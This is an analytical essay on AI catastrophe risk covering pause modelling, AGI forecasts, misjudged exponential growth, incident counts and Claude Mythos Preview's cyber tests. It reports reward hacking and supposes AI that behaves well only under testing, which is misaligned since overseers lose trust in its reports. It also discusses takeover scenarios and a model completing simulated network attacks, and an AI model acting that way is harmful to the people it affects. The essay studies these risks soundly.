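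When all compute goes to safety and a is 1, each halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, including the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months spent only on safety would be too short, and the company could not keep both promises on any schedule.

One schedule that can keep them starts with 12 months in which the company spends all its compute on safety and doesn't improve its models. The company then follows the full-speed path with one-eighth of its compute and spends the rest on safety. This schedule needs 6.8 halvings, one more than the minimum, because step hazard at full pace is as large as state hazard. It works if a is at least 0.69. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff period is 8%, compared with 75% in Gan's central case at full speed. If a is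 1, the chance falls to 2%.

Under this schedule, customers get no service for 30 months. They lose everything they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of the value of five years of service. The five-year loss looks small because, even at full speed, the first two years account for only about 7% of the five-year value. If the regulator can be sure that a is at least 1, a schedule with 7.5 months of learning reduces the customers' loss to 4.1% of the five-year value and leaves an 8% risk.

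All these numbers rest on judgments. Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the 12-month deadline from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The even split between state and step hazard and the placing of three-quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability range are assumptions. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers that give much lower median risk estimates, of 5% to 10%.

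The estimate of how much safety research helps matters most. The AI Futures Project judged that a government limit on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and derives a figure of 8.3% a month from it. The model therefore assumes that a year of research would help a lot. It can show how to use the year, but it isn't evidence for that assumption.

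### Slowing at the start of the stretch

Although the danger in Gan's model is concentrated at the end, the best time to pause is usually the beginning. For a short pause, after which the company continues along the same path, each month saves this much cumulative hazard:

v = m·A − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of spending a month with the current system. At the start of the takeoff period, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As capability rises, w rises and A falls. With safety research at its usual share, v turns negative at about month 16 of 18, so a pause in the last two months would add to the danger.

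A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with the compute for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting later helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also go out of date. If productivity triples over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts just after month nine and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Bostrom's safety windfall would speed up progress more than tenfold, so if he is right, the case for waiting could be much stronger.

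A companion paper also favors early safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, lets a regulator limit how much service customers lose, and asks how the company should divide its compute over time. On the best schedule, a little extra compute is worth the same whether it goes to safety or to customers. Its value for safety is proportional to A/√s, and its value for customers is proportional to √(q·K)/√i, where i is their share of compute and q is the quality of the models. Ignoring a small discount for later services, this gives

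s/i ∝ A² / (q·K).

Safety research should get the most compute relative to customers at the beginning, because the hazard still ahead, A, shrinks over time while model quality and compute grow. Early knowledge protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less from early cuts in service because the models are still relatively weak and compute is scarce. Compute growth alone makes the ratio of safety compute to customer compute fall by at least 10% a month.

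This result is about the ratio of safety compute to customer compute. The share of compute that goes to safety could follow a different path if capability research also changes. The ratio can rise only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the takeoff period, or if some assumptions change. For example, Gan assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute. If it depended on the absolute amount instead, there would be more reason to delay safety research.

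If customers give up services worth about two months of the average during takeoff, early spending on safety cuts a full-speed risk of 75% to 51%, and one of 25% to 14%. Customers may lose less if the extra compute comes from capability research, though. Gan cites one leading company's accounts, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. At that share, cutting capability research takes less from customers than cutting their service directly.

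### More time in danger

Slowing down means spending longer with dangerous systems. Gan cites a finding by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster technological development can lower the total risk when standing still isn't safe. Without safety research, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) / (dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

A slower pace increases the first term, state hazard, and leaves step hazard unchanged. Gan calculates that if safety research achieves nothing, stretching the takeoff from 18 to 30 months by limiting the compute for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their research with old models raises it by 16.8 points, because this slows progress most near the end, when state hazard is highest.

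This is a good argument against slowing down without using the time for safety research. Where that research works well, it can easily remove more risk than waiting adds, especially early on. In Gan's central case, a month's pause at the start adds only 0.002 to the cumulative hazard and removes about 0.119 from future hazard.

An early pause can reduce risk even when researchers learn nothing. If compute keeps growing during a 12-month pause and the company then resumes putting half of it into capability research, it passes through the more dangerous levels faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. But this assumes that each step is equally dangerous at any speed. If people make worse mistakes when progress is very fast, the unused capacity that builds up during a pause, known as an overhang, could increase the risk.

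Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress that follows outweighs the time gained, and that governments could lift the limits gradually or keep them in place.

Gan's model does not include use hazard, and some kinds of pause would increase it. Under the AI Futures Project's first option, a company could stop improving its models and spend all its compute on customers. If customers had been getting 45% of the compute, their use would more than double at once. After a year in which compute quadrupled, it would be almost nine times its original level. If each use carried the same small danger, the monthly use hazard would grow by the same factor. A pause that moves compute to safety research avoids most of this increase.

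### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down may lose its lead. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a large part of a lead that short. Amodei also calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

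In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up frontier AI development. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds. With three competing companies, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk. A common rule that served the companies' joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one company slows to that pace, the others slow only part of the way and the risk falls much less. These figures depend on the same judgments as before. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the assumed full-speed pace.

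A common rule is thus far more useful than a voluntary pause, but the US companies have no such rule. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The 69-month schedule would also finish more than four years late, so the rule would have to bind Chinese companies too.

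Lifland and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions to compete for staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work, and that staying there encourages others to race as well.

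OpenAI's position has moved closer to Anthropic's. In June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. A day later, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well a pretrained model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies could manipulate the measure. Both companies now favor some form of coordinated limit, but neither has promised to observe one if the other does not.

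### How productive safety research is

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues' experiments measured progress on known failures, not the risk of losing control. Amodei's optimism about current models and the AI Futures Project's pessimism are both informed guesses.

The length of a useful slowdown depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan considers a company that slows just enough to stay under the hazard limit and moves the freed compute to safety. By Gan's calculation, it would fall 12 months behind the full-speed schedule at the central productivity estimate, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. If half of the safety knowledge fails to carry over to stronger models during the takeoff period, Gan's schedule with a year of learning would also require research to be more productive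 than the central estimate.

A regulator could commit to either a schedule or a level of risk. A fixed limit on compute for capability research gives a predictable schedule but leaves the risk uncertain. A limit on hazard controls the risk, if assessors can measure it, but the resulting delay could outlast the country's lead. Better evidence about safety research would make this choice easier, and researchers could start collecting it before the takeoff period by testing how well safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next.

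## What the quiet early decades show

Slowing AI development costs money and may lose a country its lead, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how dangerous AI is. The most familiar evidence about the danger is that people have worked on AI since 1956 without a catastrophe. Koh and Sanguanmoo rely on this kind of evidence when they conclude that the 2023 call for a pause looks premature. How much this record should reassure anyone depends on how the danger builds up.

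### Weighing fifteen quiet years

Suppose AI development lasts twenty years, compute doubles every six months, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%. The cumulative hazard H is then 1.386. Suppose also that the first fifteen years pass without a catastrophe.

If the danger is use hazard, which grows with compute, all but 1/1,024 of it falls in the last ten doublings. The hazard over the first fifteen years is then only 0.00135, so the chance of getting through them was e^(−0.00135), or about 99.9%. If the danger is the same every year, the hazard over those fifteen years is three-quarters of the total hazard H, or 1.04, and the chance of getting through them was about 35%.

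If AI is harmless, fifteen quiet years were certain. Dividing that 100% by the chance of fifteen quiet years if AI is dangerous gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the odds that AI is harmless should rise. The ratio is 2.8 if the danger is the same every year, which is real evidence of safety, but only 1.001 if the danger rises with use, which is almost no evidence.

The table follows someone who began with even odds that AI was harmless or dangerous, and so with a 37.5% chance of catastrophe overall.

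| How danger builds up | Share of hazard in first 15 years | Chance of 15 quiet years | Chance that AI is dangerous, after the quiet | Chance of catastrophe in the last 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% | 37.5% |
| In a straight line from zero | 56% | 46% | 31% | 14% |
| The same every year | 75% | 35% | 26% | 7.7% |

Under use hazard, this person is in as much danger after fifteen quiet years as at the start, and has only five years left to prepare. A longer quiet period does eventually give some reassurance, because the chance of nineteen quiet years was 71%, and the chance of nineteen and a half was 50%. But by then the person has hardly any time left to act on that reassurance.

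Most people don't know which row applies. Suppose someone gives harmless AI a 50% chance and splits the rest equally between use hazard and constant yearly danger. After fifteen quiet years, the chances are roughly 60% for harmless AI, 30% for use hazard and 10% for constant danger. The quiet years mostly lower the chance of constant danger, which would probably have caused a catastrophe early. The chance of catastrophe in the final five years is still 25%.

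Among the economists' models of adoption, Acemoglu and Lensman's corresponds to the last row of the table, and Gans's is closer to the first.

### Counting by years or by doublings

Step hazard is the risk that comes with each advance in capability, which in this example means each doubling of compute. Thirty of the forty doublings happen in the first fifteen years. That is three-quarters of the total, the same share as when counting by years, so the chance that those years are quiet is again 35%. The two methods give the same result whenever compute grows at a steady rate.

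Counting by years and counting by doublings give different results when the pace of growth changes. If compute doubles every two years for the first decade and every six months after that, the first fifteen years contain 15 of 25 doublings, and the chance that those years are quiet rises to 44%. If compute doesn't grow at all for fifteen years, that period contains no doublings, so its quiet is reassuring evidence only to someone counting by years.

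### Thirty years at one MIPS

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought something close to that extreme had happened to AI. In the late 1990s, many veteran researchers expected human-level AI to take centuries, because half a century of work had produced machines that barely matched an insect. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, replied that AI research had stalled for thirty of those years. Computing power in general grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but a typical AI program still had only about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout that period.

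AI programs ran at roughly 1 MIPS from the 1960s through the 1980s for financial reasons. In the 1960s, AI laboratories had machines that cost a few million dollars. After funding fell, they used aging computers for most of the 1970s, and in the 1980s they bought workstations for about $10,000 each. *Robot* (Moravec, 1998) explains that as computing got cheaper, laboratories bought more machines instead of more powerful ones. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

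Most of these figures are consistent. Moravec says computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s. At those rates, capacity doubled 16.7 times from 1960 to 1990, growing about 104,000-fold. Going from 1 to 500 MIPS in eight years takes nine doublings, slightly more than one a year. The prices he quotes imply a smaller gain, though, because the cost of a 1-MIPS machine fell only a few thousandfold before adjusting for inflation.

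The freeze may also have ended earlier than he suggests. He writes that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s, and his own desktop computer ran at 20 MIPS in 1992. Yearly doubling from 1 MIPS in 1990 would have given only 4 MIPS by then. The thirty years may therefore have included about three doublings instead of none, still far fewer than 17. The number of machines also grew, so total AI compute use rose even while each program had little to work with.

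Chess supports Moravec's explanation. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving while much of AI stalled. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that Moravec rates as equal to 3 million MIPS at chess. Oil exploration and intelligence gathering, which also had access to the largest computers, were exceptions too.

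The economist Robin Hanson, not fully convinced, pointed out in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that if each researcher's computing power sets the pace, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but that a handful of people could not do enough trial and error. He had also tried a specialized parallel supercomputer and got only about twice the speed of his desktop machine.

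Hanson also objected that many researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these fields seemed to need too much computing power. Those researchers chose problems where they thought the main obstacle was how much a program knew, which faster chips might not help with. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases. Later progress supports Moravec, since language models acquire their knowledge through training that uses enormous amounts of compute.

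If Moravec is right, the disappointments of 1960 to 1990 are poor evidence about what AI can do with far more compute. The absence of catastrophes in those decades is also poor evidence that later systems will be safe, because a program running at 1 MIPS could hardly have caused one.

### Forecasting from past failure

Forecasters have also tried to work out how much the lack of human-level AI so far tells us about when it will arrive. The most thorough attempt is Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and each year learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet.

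His starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from past trials alone. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). If each of the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed trial, the chance of success is 1/66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years.

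Davidson therefore lets the user choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v),

where v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. A smaller v makes each failure count for more. Davidson mostly sets v to 1, and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is then

m / (N + n + m − 1).

| Chance in the first year | Chance per year after 64 failures | Fall caused by the failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
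|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 97% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 56% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 39% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 18% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 6% | 1.5% |

Davidson's central choice for the starting yearly chance of AGI is 1/300. From there, 64 years of failure should lower the estimate by less than a fifth, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be surprised by a few decades without it. He concludes that anyone who used this method in 2021 and put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have been skeptical before counting any failures.

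Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% rise in the compute used for the largest AI system, or as a 1% rise in the total years researchers have worked on AI. The central estimate for 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. The last two are higher because he expected researcher-years and compute to grow quickly, so more trials would fit into the same sixteen years. Compute has recently grown fivefold a year, which is about 160 trials a year.

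Davidson combines them by giving each kind of trial a weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the chance that AGI is impossible. After adjusting these weights for the failures so far, he estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036.

The weakest part of the method is the first-trial probability. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the method depends very heavily on this one number, which comes from a subjective choice of comparisons. Davidson agrees that it matters most and calls his own arguments for it fairly weak. His comparisons include eleven ambitious scientific and technical efforts, which took a median of 75 years, and mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Reviewers suggested less encouraging comparisons, such as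 immortality and the cheap conversion of lead into gold.

Epoch AI's summary also gives the first-trial probability as 4%, apparently confusing it with the estimate for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise the estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%, which shows how sensitive the method is to this number.

Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which addresses the objection that the chance of success changes as research advances. These models gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler method's.

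He also tried starting the count in 2000, around when enough computing power to match a human brain became affordable. This is close to Moravec's argument, since it treats earlier failures as uninformative. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the later start raises the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 9% to 12%.

Davidson's 8% is best read as what an isolated observer could have concluded from effort and failure alone. He deliberately left out evidence of how close AI was to human ability, and even listed as a weakness that the method's near-term estimates were too high. Forecasts moved because people saw what the new systems could do, and his figure now looks far too low beside Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and Ord's of 2038.

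### Why compute-based forecasts came out too late

Forecasters can also use estimates of how much compute AGI needs and when developers will have it. In 1998, for example, Moravec estimated that a computer needs 1,000 MIPS to match the human retina and multiplied this by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. The result was 100 million MIPS, which he expected cheap computers to reach in the 2020s.

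In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made a much more detailed forecast, Biological Anchors. Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses about how much compute AGI would need, based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The median date for AGI was 2053. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, the forecast was right that more compute would keep producing better AI and close on spending and chip prices, and its main error was on software.

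Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Cotra expected them to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, but the measured gain was closer to threefold a year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed somewhat slower progress for AGI. Later research found that efficiency can improve ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was an easy one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

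"Effective compute" combines growth in compute with gains from software. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, as did Davidson in a 2023 update of the model. In 2025 John Crox used Epoch AI's figures, which include some projections, and got 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI at roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Closing that gap would take 21.6 years at the slower rate and 11.7 at the faster one.

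An error in the amount of compute needed matters much less. If AGI needs a hundred times more than expected, it arrives less than four years later at the slower rate and about two years later at the faster one. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, for example, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate for the brain that was only a tenth as large but also gave a date of 2020 or 2030, though for a more expensive computer. Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's paper alongside Hanson, offered a rough estimate a hundred times larger than Moravec's. With computing power doubling every year, that would add less than seven years.

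When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's updated model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date fits current opinion, but it hasn't yet proved correct. Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the date that is now the median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had warned that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates.

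Software progress also affects how strong the evidence from a quiet past is. If danger comes with each doubling of effective compute, anyone who counts only chips will miss many of the doublings. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute doubles almost twice as fast as Cotra and Davidson expected.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

People without a model do much worse. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition and found that they accounted for only a small part of the growth. According to Timmers and Wagenaar's summary in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), most people responded to about 20% of the exponent when they saw numbers and 4% when they saw a graph. Leaving aside a second factor that varied from person to person, they treated a quantity that doubles at every step as if it grew by about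 15% or 3% per step, respectively.

Timmers and Wagenaar describe an index that rises from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years. After another five years it will reach 22,026, which many people find hard to believe. To test whether people make smaller errors when the numbers fall instead, the researchers gave 35 students in Utrecht a set of decreasing series. Among the students who predicted future values, the best quarter were about right, and the typical student accounted for more than half of the exponent. People may likewise find it easier to project the falling price of a fixed amount of AI work than the growing amount of work that AI does.

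The wording of the question also affects people's answers. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 young people, nearly all of them Swiss university students, about an epidemic that began with 974 cases (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other that they doubled every three days. Both versions lead to about a million cases after thirty days.

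The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Adding 26% of the original number every day would give about 8,600, so the first group's median was much closer to linear growth than to the correct answer. The second group's median was equivalent to about eight doublings instead of ten. About 90% of the first group and 67% of the second guessed too low, although most people in both groups thought the others would underestimate. Participants also greatly underestimated how many cases a slower growth rate would prevent, which suggests that the public may also undervalue a slowdown in AI.

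People misjudge past growth too. Lammers and colleagues, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), asked Americans how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. On average, their answers were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, which understated the growth by 45.7%. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a paper on a later replication, reports that Lammers and colleagues reduced the error by taking people through the arithmetic step by step.

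This error makes a quiet past look safer than it was. In the twenty-year example, someone who pictures AI use rising in a straight line from zero will think the first fifteen years contained 56% of all use, when the true share was 0.1%. If danger grows with use, they will calculate a likelihood ratio of 2.2 in favor of safety, although the correct ratio is almost exactly 1.

Many participants in these experiments guessed too low even though they usually had to assume that growth would continue. Without that assumption, low guesses can sometimes be sensible, because most real exponential growth eventually slows down. Quick intuitive answers also differ from professional forecasts. Cotra's model handled exponential growth correctly, but its forecast was too late because it used a bad estimate of the growth rate.

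### What quiet does rule out

A quiet past is good evidence against very high levels of danger. A cumulative hazard of 3 leaves only a 5% chance of quiet. If the danger is the same every year, fifteen quiet years therefore make a yearly hazard above 0.2 unlikely, and thirty quiet years lower that limit to 0.1, so the next year looks safer the longer the quiet lasts.

Under use hazard, where each use of AI carries the same small risk, a trillion uses without a catastrophe make a risk above three in a trillion per use unlikely. After two trillion such uses, that limit halves. But the next doubling adds as many uses as there have been so far, so the upper limit on the expected number of catastrophes during it is always three, which would mean a 95% chance of at least one. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the absence of catastrophes alone.

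If the danger comes from state hazard, a period without a catastrophe is evidence mostly about the systems that already exist. If a model is in use for three years without a catastrophe, its monthly hazard is unlikely to be above 3/36, or about 8%. But developers usually replace their best model long before three years have passed, and the new model has no track record.

Some philosophers think that survivors can't learn even this much about disasters that would kill everyone. Nobody could look back on such a disaster, so every observer sees a quiet past, whether the world is dangerous or not. On this view, the likelihood ratio is always 1. People in the field call this blind spot an "anthropic shadow".

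Their opponents reply that survival is evidence that the world is harmless. Imagine 1,000 harmless worlds and 1,000 dangerous ones with the constant yearly danger from the first example. After fifteen years, people are still alive in all the harmless worlds but in only about 354 of the dangerous ones. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of world they live in should put the chance that it is dangerous at 26%, as in the earlier calculation. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a volley from fifty marksmen has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have considered the question if he had died.

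The reply is more convincing for AI, since most people alive today were born before the rapid growth in compute began. They could have estimated their chances beforehand, and they can revise that estimate now. The idea of a shadow is stronger for disasters in the distant past, such as asteroid impacts that might have prevented humans from evolving. The dispute hardly matters for use hazard, because the likelihood ratio for the early years is close to 1 either way.

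Both sides can learn from accidents that leave survivors. If small accidents with AI are much more common than large ones, as they are in many industries, a long period without any would be reassuring. AI has not had such a record since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

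## When warning signs appear

If small accidents with AI are much more common than catastrophes, people will probably see some accidents before a catastrophe and have time to act. But when AI use grows exponentially, they have much less time than the rarity of catastrophes suggests.

### From the first incident to the first catastrophe

Suppose each unit of AI use carries a small chance of a minor incident and a smaller chance of a catastrophe, and that minor incidents are r times as frequent. If the first minor incident typically happens when cumulative use reaches some amount U, the first catastrophe typically happens at r·U. Cumulative use doubles as often as current use does, so if use doubles every T months, the typical gap between the two is

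T · log₂(r).

| Minor incidents per catastrophe (r) | Typical gap if use doubles every 7 months | Typical gap if use doubles every 9 months | Chance of less than a year's warning (7-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 months | 30 months | 25% |
| 100 | 46 months | 60 months | 3% |
| 1,000 | 70 months | 90 months | 0.3% |

If minor incidents were a hundred times as common as catastrophes and use stayed constant, the first catastrophe would typically take a hundred times as long to arrive as the first incident, a century instead of a year, for example. When use doubles every seven months, the catastrophe typically comes less than four years after the incident. Making catastrophes ten times rarer adds only 23 months to that gap, and a typical warning of ten years would require about 145,000 minor incidents per catastrophe.

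These gaps are medians, and the actual gap can differ a lot by chance. At a ratio of 100, it is between 35 and 58 months half of the time. The chance that the catastrophe comes before any minor incident is 1/(1 + r), where r is the ratio. That is about 1% at a ratio of 100 and 9% at a ratio of 10.

Most of the minor incidents also come late. Of the hundred expected before the catastrophe, only about ten happen in the first half of the warning period, and fifty happen in the last seven months.

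### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the ratio of minor incidents to catastrophes stays the same, but a catastrophe may require an ability that earlier systems lack. Suppose AI use has already caused 1,000 minor incidents when a new model gains that ability, and that from then on there is one catastrophe for every hundred minor incidents. AI use has grown so much by then that the next hundred incidents take only about a month. The first catastrophe would therefore typically happen about a month after it became possible, even though minor incidents had been occurring for years.

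Fixes can lengthen the time between the first warning and a catastrophe. If developers learn enough from each incident to halve the danger per use every time use doubles, the monthly danger stays flat, and the wait is the much longer one for constant use. But some fixes stop only the small failures. If a filter prevents nine out of ten minor incidents and no catastrophes, the ratio of minor incidents to catastrophes falls from 100 to 10. The first warning then comes 23 months closer to the catastrophe, which is not delayed.

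The formula also fails if AI systems behave well only when people test them. Developers would then see few incidents in their tests however dangerous the systems were in use.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues that people may also fail to act on a warning they can see. He describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley filled a room with smoke while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

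Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected no such signal before AGI, because people could explain away every impressive result. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for example, people learned mostly that a computer could win at chess with methods of little use for anything else.

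Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

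Two famous misjudgments can't show how often experts are wrong, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. He was also writing about signs that AGI is close, and an accident that damages another company's computers is harder to explain away than a victory at chess.

Economic statistics may be no better as a warning. In December 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people could reach a "point of no return", where they have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, before the world economy grew noticeably faster. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth the price to a political faction but far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Companies also need years to design new products and build factories, while a political or military takeover might take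 less time.

As a precedent, Kokotajlo points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world economic growth picked up only around 1850. He says that one analogy proves little and that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. He claims only that the two need not happen at the same time, which is enough to make growth figures an unreliable warning.

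### Why small failures may come first

Paul Christiano expects a more gradual change. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano thinks the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within one. If progress is that gradual, people will use weaker systems widely before anyone builds a catastrophic one, and the weaker systems will probably fail in smaller ways first.

Kokotajlo doesn't rule this out. He calls such failures "warning shots" and describes a scenario with plenty of them. In that scenario, people are alarmed about AI, but the point of no return still comes before growth accelerates. So the disagreement is partly about where to look for warnings.

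The history of reward hacking supports Christiano. Developers train AI systems by rewarding success, and reward hacking occurs when a system finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Language models later found shortcuts such as looking up answers online. So researchers have had years to study the problem, which was harmless in its early forms.

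Gradual progress in each ability can still produce a sudden danger. A reader discussing Yudkowsky's essay imagines a system that needs three abilities to be dangerous and gains them one at a time. Its failures would look minor while it lacked the third, but by the time it gained that ability, developers would probably have improved the first two far beyond human level.

### What the incident counts measure

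The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). That is a rise of 55%, a rate that would double the count about every 19 months. A separate OECD count reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

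Recorded incidents rose during 2025, but installed compute tripled, so recorded incidents per unit of compute fell by about half. AI may have become safer to use, or journalists may have covered a smaller share of incidents. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media attention and that reporters cover only some incidents. The OECD's count is also based on news reports.

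More recent figures are even harder to interpret. The database added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, a rate of almost 600 a year. But Atherton (2026) explains that the editors were also working through older reports and the batch includes a cluster of stories from Kosovo.

The kinds of incident matter more than the total. Many entries concern scams that use faked voices or videos, or accidents with driverless cars. Counting deepfake scams doesn't help estimate r for loss of control of AI, because they aren't small versions of that danger. Incidents in which AI agents act on their own are more relevant, and the AI Incident Database (2026) noted a pronounced cluster of them between February and April.

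### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a warning sign that had come from tests. Its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this. A month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

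Another test shows how a modest improvement can cross a threshold. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. Anyone tracking only complete attacks would have seen no progress before then, even though the average number of steps completed had been rising steadily. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

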